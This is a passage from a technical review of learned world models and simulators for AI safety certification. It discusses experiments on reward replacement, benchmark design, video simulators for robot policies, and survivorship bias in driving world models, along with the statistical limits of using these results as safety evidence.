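The experiment shows that a developer has to test for the intended terms separately, because a network can forecast accurately without them. It doesn't prove that the network lacked information about forces, which might have been present in a form that a little extra training could not extract. A larger network trained on more varied data might also learn Newton's laws, since rules of thumb would work less well on such data.

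### Changing the reward after training

If prediction doesn't supply the terms, the developer can name them in advance. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) added named properties to DreamerV3 and tested whether the resulting model could be used for a new goal. Their experiment tests the claim in Oh's tutorial that a developer can redefine the goal and keep the model. They assume that the dynamics stay the same and that the old and new rewards depend on the same short list of properties, which the user supplies.

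Their model works out the reward in two steps. It first estimates the probability of each possible set of property values *s*, and then applies a reward rule that the user has written:

P(*r* | latent state) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*r* | *s*) × P(*s* | latent state).

Only the second factor comes from learning, so the user can replace the reward rule without retraining the model. Suppose the delivery robot's model has learned that route A leaves the exit blocked with probability 0.2. If the company changes the reward to 10 for a delivery that leaves the exit clear and 0 for one that leaves it blocked, the expected reward of route A becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8. Route B's expected reward is still 9, so a planner would switch to route B.

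Tamassia and colleagues tested the method in five small environments: two flat grids with four rooms, two three-dimensional versions of these, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the four-room environments, the named properties were the agent's coordinates. They trained the agent to reach the centre of one room and then moved the goal to the opposite room. In Sokoban, the named properties were the boxes' coordinates, and they moved the places where the boxes had to go.

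They first let a planner use the altered model without further training. With correct labels for the named properties throughout the original training, the planner succeeded in 102 of 135 attempts (75.6 per cent). With labels only for certain places, such as the centres of the rooms, it succeeded in 69.6 per cent. The same planner reached 79.3 per cent with a perfect simulator, only five more successes than the fully labelled model achieved, so most of the failures seem to reflect the planner's limited search. However, with either set of labels, the planner failed all nine attempts at the hardest task in the larger three-dimensional environment.

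They also trained new policies inside the altered models and compared them with Dreamer, which first had to learn the new reward from relabelled records. With full labels, the new policies adapted almost immediately in all five environments. Dreamer failed to adapt when its world model was held fixed. When the world model could change, Dreamer adapted only in the smaller flat grid. Dreamer had not reliably learned the original task in the larger grid or in Sokoban, so its failures there may come partly from poor experience and are weaker evidence that its model was tied to the old reward.

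The labels made the reward replaceable, and with them the model also performed just as well when Tamassia and colleagues stopped reconstruction from shaping its latent states. The same change badly damaged Dreamer's performance. Labels for the properties that matter can thus partly replace image reconstruction as a training signal.

Tamassia and colleagues point out that a model trained with labels for only a few places may start to assign those labels everywhere. If one of the labelled places becomes the new goal, the model may then predict a reward where there is none. They counter this with a penalty on overconfident labels. A verifier that uses a model trained on partial labels would face the same risk. A model trained only on labelled cases of blocked exits might report blocked exits everywhere, and one trained only on clear exits might never report a blocked one.

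The method works only with the listed properties. The Sokoban model has terms only for the positions of the boxes, so a user could write a rule that keeps a box out of a corner but not one that keeps the player out of it. The latent state might well contain the player's position, since the agent needs it to move, but the user has no term for it. This is successful reuse within an ontology that someone chose for a family of goals, so it supports the case for adequacy but provides little evidence about neutrality.

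### Changing the objects instead of the reward

A safety case may also have to hold when the world changes. *RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent a world model made of readable rules and moved it to worlds in which familiar objects behave differently. A language model first plays an ordinary survival game and writes rules about roles, such as an object that yields a material when the player uses the right tool. In a new world, the rules stay fixed while the agent revises which object has which role and how much it yields.

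The experiments used seven altered worlds where, for example, cows may attack the player or stone may yield diamonds. Before the move to these worlds, RoleWorld and WorldCoder, a rival that expresses its model as a program, had learned only in the ordinary game. With a small language model choosing the actions, RoleWorld earned an average reward of 6.5 and WorldCoder earned 2.5. With a stronger language model, the averages were 8.1 and 2.7. In the world that combined all three types of change, RoleWorld's reward fell to about 3 with either language model.

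When Xiao and colleagues replaced the small language model with a hand-designed planner but kept the same form of world model and method of revising it, the average reward rose from 6.5 to 12.2. Much of a task score can therefore come from the planner, so judging a world model requires measuring its predictions separately.

They did this in a further experiment, which comes closer than the others to what a safety bound requires. They corrupted the model, let it correct itself through interaction, and compared its predictions with the true rules on 213 fixed combinations of state and action. They measured the difference in total variation, the distance that the simulation lemma uses, and counted a missing prediction as completely wrong so that gaps in the model would not pass for accuracy.

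After 300 interactions, the average error was below 4 per cent when Xiao and colleagues had corrupted only the roles. When they had replaced 90 per cent of the numerical and other parameters with wrong values, it had fallen from about 51 to 15 per cent. They reasonably call such predictions useful for choosing actions, but the predictions would be far too inaccurate for a certificate. If a checked policy met an average error of 4 per cent at every step, then under the lemma the predicted and true probabilities of harm could differ by as much as 0.08 after two steps, which is more than the delivery robot's limit of 0.05. At 15 per cent, the bound on this difference would exceed 1 after seven steps.

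The comparison also covers only the direct effects of the agent's own actions, leaving out other creatures' movements and the gradual effects of needs such as hunger. These account for many of the dangers in a survival game, so a small error on the 213 combinations would not show that the model predicts harm well.

### Questions unknown during learning

All the models so far faced tasks that their designers had in mind during training. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a test that removes this advantage. The learner first explores an environment without receiving rewards or knowing what tasks will follow. It then faces scored tasks in a related but different environment. WorldTest scores only the learner's answers, so it can compare people with programs that represent the world in different ways.

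AutumnBench puts this test into practice with 43 small grid worlds and 129 tasks. The learner has to fill in hidden parts of a sequence of images in some tasks, make a plan in others, and notice that the rules have changed in the rest. Warrier and colleagues found that 517 people did better than three leading AI models of the time. Giving the AI models more computing time helped in some environments and made little difference in others. Later AI models may well have narrowed the gap, but the test's design will remain useful after these scores are out of date.

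The benchmark comes closest to testing whether a world model's content is neutral, because the learner isn't given one known reward and so can't discard information irrelevant to it. In the delivery building, this would mean letting the robot wander without a task, then asking whether the exit was blocked while its camera pointed elsewhere. A learner that had kept only delivery times would fail, while passing would show that the learner's model can be used to answer this question and perhaps others like it.

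Even so, three families of tasks are a small sample of the questions a safety specification might raise. A program could do well on hidden images and still fail to give an accurate probability for an event that occurs once in 10,000 steps. The tasks also use the same grids and general style as the exploration phase, and a learner could pick these up from experience with similar puzzles. Success would therefore make neutrality more plausible only for environments of that type.

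### How far task scores are from a certificate

Most of these experiments use games or grids in which the researchers know the true rules. This lets them measure a model's errors, but it also keeps the worlds small. Cart Pole's state has four numbers, and the largest four-room grid that Tamassia and colleagues used has five-by-five rooms. An effect that appears in these worlds may well appear in larger ones, where there is more for a model to leave out, but a remedy that works in them needs much more testing to show that it would work in larger ones too.

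The number of trials is also small. Tamassia and colleagues ran each planning task nine times, with three attempts for each of three trained models. Even if all nine attempts succeeded and were independent, a failure rate as high as about 0.28 would be consistent with the result at the 95 per cent level. Attempts with the same model are not really independent, so the uncertainty is larger. Nine attempts are enough to compare two training methods but not to support a limit of 0.05 on the failure rate.

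A greater difficulty is that nearly all the scores measure reward, task success or average prediction error, so a model could improve on every score and still become worse at predicting a specific hazard, such as a blocked exit. None of these experiments compares the risk a verifier certified under a safety specification with how often the harm occurred.

A more informative experiment would train several models on the same records with different objectives, and choose the safety rule only after training. Researchers would then use each model to certify policies increasingly different from the one that produced the records, and run those policies to count the actual violations. They could do this in the environments they already use, since adding a fire exit to a grid is no harder than adding a goal.

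## Learned simulators used to test robots and vehicles

Developers already use learned world models to test policies before running them on a robot or in a car. This is the nearest practical counterpart to the proposed safety designs, but it produces estimates rather than proofs. A tester runs a policy in the simulator many times and counts the failures. A million simulated runs can measure the failure rate inside the simulator very precisely, but they don't show how far the simulator differs from the world. Dalrymple and colleagues put trained black-box simulators like these at level 1. The simulators also model cluttered tables and city streets, which scientists understand much less well than the electricity grids that ARIA considered for its early demonstrations.

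### Robot policies in generated video

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests eight versions of a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a two-armed robot. The simulator is Veo 2, a text-to-video model, trained further on recordings of robots at work. Given a starting image and a series of planned arm positions, it generates what the robot's four cameras would show. The policy uses those images to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and mark the attempt as a success or a failure.

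The researchers used five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They ran the same combinations on real robots, and the whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator accurately ranked the eight policies by how well they did in reality, but it predicted lower success rates than the real ones.

They also used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to the scenes, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. The simulator predicted that the best policy's performance would fall least with extra toys, more with a new background, and most when the object to pick up was unfamiliar. The real trials largely matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. That figure is rough because it is based on only four kinds of change, and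 four pairs of unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least as high about 7 per cent of the time.

### A good ranking can hide a large error

Besides measuring correlation, Choromanski and colleagues scored ranking errors. For each policy, they found the others that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, and took the largest difference in real-world success among those pairs. The score is the average of these differences, so a perfect ranking scores 0. The score for the four kinds of change was 0.06.

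Neither measure shows whether the predicted rates are right. Suppose a simulator underestimates the delivery robot's risk of blocking the fire exit, predicting a fifth of the true risk for every policy. "Always A" then scores 0.04 instead of 0.20, and a policy that takes route A in half of its runs scores 0.02 instead of 0.10. The ranking and the correlation are both perfect, but both policies appear to meet the 0.05 limit when neither does. A correct ranking is enough for a developer choosing which version of a policy to keep working on, but a verifier has to check the rate itself against the limit.

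Although the video simulator underestimated success, it may not have erred on the safe side, because a simulator that underestimates success can also underestimate harm. If the simulated gripper fails to pick up a knife, for example, the video can't show the robot dropping it.

The real trials are also too few to rule out rare harms. Even if all 1,600 had tested a single policy without any harmful event, the 95 per cent upper bound on the policy's risk of causing harm would be about 0.0019 per trial.

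### Searching for unsafe behaviour

Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator for red teaming, or deliberately looking for failures. A Gemini model filtered generated scenes, keeping those that contained a hazard, where a safe response depended on both the image and the request, and where part of the request was ambiguous. In one scene, the simulated robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

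This seems the best use of such a simulator, because a tester can check each alarm on a real robot, and a false alarm only wastes a test. A hazard the simulator misses may never be tested on a real robot. The published results are examples, so they don't show how often the simulator misses hazards. To find out, researchers would also have to recreate a sample of the scenes in which the simulator showed nothing wrong.

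The paper reports that the simulator has trouble with physical contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears while the gripper is handling something else. The simulator also can't yet generate consistent video from several cameras for a minute or more. These limits matter for safety because many injuries involve contact, and some happen long after the robot has finished. For example, broken glass left on a floor may cut somebody an hour later, which an eight-second video won't show.

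Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in their review *Towards Safe World Models* that a simulator's value as evidence depends on how independent it is of the system under test. In this study of Gemini Robotics policies, Gemini models from the same company captioned the training videos, edited the scenes and selected the hazards. If the models and policies all failed to recognize hot pans as a hazard, for example, the search might never produce a scene with one. The trials on real robots were therefore the most independent part of the evaluation.

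### Driving records with hardly any crashes

Developers of self-driving cars have far more recordings than developers of household robots, but the recordings contain few crashes because competent drivers rarely crash. According to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a model trained on these recordings learns what follows a dangerous situation almost entirely from cases that ended safely, so it may predict that a dangerous manoeuvre is as safe as a cautious one.

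*CounterScene* (2026), which turns recorded traffic scenes into simulated crashes, describes recordings in which other drivers prevent a collision, such as when a merging car gives way or a following car slows down in time. A model trained on many such scenes can learn to predict that other drivers will always make room. A driving policy that relies on this prediction will do well in the simulator but badly on a road where another driver isn't paying attention.

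This problem is worse than ordinary poor coverage. Suppose the delivery company deletes the record of every run that ended with a blocked exit. Once it has 59 clean runs on route A, the earlier calculation puts the risk below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, although the true risk is still 0.2. The calculation is valid only if the records include every bad outcome. If they don't, collecting more records increases the verifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

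Safety interventions can similarly distort driving records. If a safety driver brakes just before a collision, the log may pair the action the car had planned with the outcome of the driver's braking. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on such pairs would learn to predict that outcome from an action that was never carried out. The evidence they cite comes from training a policy in simulation, so it doesn't show how often this has affected driving simulators in use.

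### What bad driving added to ReSim

Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) report in *ReSim* that models trained only on expert driving produce "consistently safe yet inaccurate imaginations". When they gave Vista, an earlier model, a path that led off the road, the video it generated didn't follow that path. They trained their own model, ReSim, on about 4 million clips of driving video, 85,000 clips labelled with the car's path, and 88,000 clips (about 2 per cent of the total) from CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator. In CARLA, one agent drove well while another chose its steering and speed at random, so it could make dangerous mistakes without hurting anyone.

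The researchers also trained a version without the CARLA clips.

| Test | Without CARLA clips | With CARLA clips | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the requested path (lower is better) | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Driving score after choosing between two planners (higher is better) | 69.7 | 74.1 | 94.2 |

The measuring tool gives a deviation of 0.58 even for real video, so the CARLA clips removed about half of the error above that level. The second test used 300 difficult scenes in which one planner failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video of each plan, a separate model scored the videos, and the car followed the plan whose video scored higher. Each planner alone scored about 47, and averaging their plans gave 66.8. The CARLA clips closed a little less than a fifth of the remaining gap to a perfect choice.

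The path measurements in the table come from ordinary, competent driving. For dangerous paths, Yang and colleagues asked people to compare videos from different models, and ReSim got the most votes for realism and following the path. A viewer can see whether the car leaves the road as instructed, but probably can't judge whether a real car would have hit the barrier at that speed.

The model that scored the videos learned from CARLA's penalty score, which counts collisions along with other faults, such as driving too slowly, so a verifier couldn't tell whether a low score meant a crash or slow driving. The crashes also follow CARLA's physics, which may differ from those of a real road. Adding examples of bad driving made the simulator follow instructions better and helped it choose between plans, but these tests don't establish that it gives the right probability of a collision.

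Yang and colleagues also found that the standard training objective was a poor fit for driving. Their model learns by removing noise from video. When there is little noise, it can repair a frame by averaging the neighbouring ones, without learning how cars move. They therefore increased the share of training on the noisier half of the range from a half to two thirds, and added a penalty for errors in the motion between frames. Their sample videos became more consistent. As with the network trained on planetary orbits, the objective influenced what the simulator got right even without a reward.

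### Real crashes and generated ones

Another way to fill the gap is to train on real accidents. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* combines accident videos with routine driving to produce a "neutral world model", and tests how well the model guides a car's choices in staged pedestrian crossings. "Neutral" here means that the model is not biased towards safe or dangerous outcomes. This is narrower than goal neutrality, but it addresses the error that matters most for a driving certificate.

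A learned simulator can misestimate risk if its training videos show outcomes in the wrong proportions. Suppose a risky way of overtaking ends in a crash once in 100 attempts, but a developer trains the model on equal numbers of crashes and safe outcomes. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its data will simulate a crash in 50 per cent of attempts. The developer can correct this if they know the true rate, but they may have built the model to estimate it. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that heavily oversampling rare events can distort how common they appear.

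Usable crash data are also scarce. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) explains that the data come as police-style reports, videos, reconstructed paths and records of near misses, and that only a small fraction contain complete and consistent trajectories. Its system, CrashSim, therefore keeps a small library of real cases and uses language models to help turn them into new scenarios. This can produce varied, believable crashes, but a small library can't show how often each kind happens.

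CounterScene starts from recordings that ended safely and changes one driver's behaviour, for example by making a following car brake too late. Such scenes are useful for both training and testing a planner. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), adding generated dangerous scenes to the training data of two planners cut their collision rates by 16 to 18 percentage points, from 28.0 and 37.5 per cent. Data that showed only the car recovering from its own deviations, with no hostile vehicle, cut the rates by 4.2 and 2.8 points. Simulated crashes can improve a planner in this way without giving the right probability of real ones.

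### Waymo's account of rare events

Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, announced a learned simulator called the Waymo World Model. The company says its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions more in simulation. It argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own road data learns from too little experience, so it built its model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained the model further to produce the images and laser distance measurements that its cars use.

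Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, by moving other road users, or by giving the car different driving instructions. The company's examples include a tornado, a flooded street, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. The model can depict things that no Waymo car has met, which makes it a serious attempt to supply missing content. But the announcement gives no figures for how closely simulated outcomes match real ones. A flooded street can look realistic even if the simulated car loses its grip at the wrong depth of water.

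Waymo also uses the model to test whether its car could safely have driven on instead of giving way. The answer depends on what the other driver would have done, but the recording shows only what happened when Waymo's car gave way. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that such questions are difficult because a model can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without being able to show how safety changes as visibility gets worse. Zou, who works on safety assurance at the University of York, adds that the model often doesn't include the assumptions and limits on which a safety claim depends.

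According to Waymo, older simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene produce visibly broken images when the car strays too far from the original route, while its new model's images stay realistic. This makes the new model more useful, but it also removes a visible sign that the simulation is unreliable. A tester can't tell from a convincing image of a junction whether the other driver's reaction is made up.

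### Tracing harm back to the model

Road experience on this scale can reveal errors that no laboratory test would find. A hazard that happens once in a million miles would happen about 200 times in 200 million. If the simulator predicts 20 such events and the cars record 200, the developer knows something is badly wrong. A developer with a smaller fleet would need much longer to notice the mismatch, and one that updates its software often has fewer miles for each version.

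Finding the cause is harder. Wang and colleagues reviewed 163 works on world-model safety and concluded that many show a failure in the model or its planning, but fewer trace that failure to the system's actions and their consequences. They give no count for either group and don't claim to cover every study, so their conclusion is a judgement about the literature rather than a measured rate.

Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest point at which something relevant to safety went wrong. If the training data lacked an action, for example, they attribute the failure to the data, even though the model and the planner later passed the error on. A collision could result from the model making a bad prediction, the planner not using a good one, or the brakes responding late. In their review, they find that studies of real systems often lack the records needed to tell these causes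 apart, and they leave the attribution unresolved in such cases.

Even when the model is clearly at fault, field evidence can't show whether its objective, its data or its size caused the error. Choromanski and colleagues expect training on more varied recordings of robots handling objects to stop objects from appearing out of nowhere in the simulation. They may be right, but an objective that gives little weight to small objects, or a model that is too small, could produce the same fault.

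ReSim deviated from the requested path by 0.86, against 1.89 for Vista. In a controlled comparison, removing the CARLA clips from ReSim's training data raised its deviation to 1.18, so those clips account for about a third of the difference. The rest could come from the different video generator, the other training data or the changes to the objective, and the path measurements don't separate these.

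Wang and colleagues recommend testing whether a learned model's errors lead to unsafe decisions. Testers would give the model and an independent, trusted simulator or test track the same starting situation and set of plans. They would then count how often the model wrongly marks a plan as safe, and measure how much worse its chosen plan is than the best one available. Wang and colleagues present this as a proposal, not an established method. To find out why the errors occur, developers would also have to compare models that differ only in objective, data or size.
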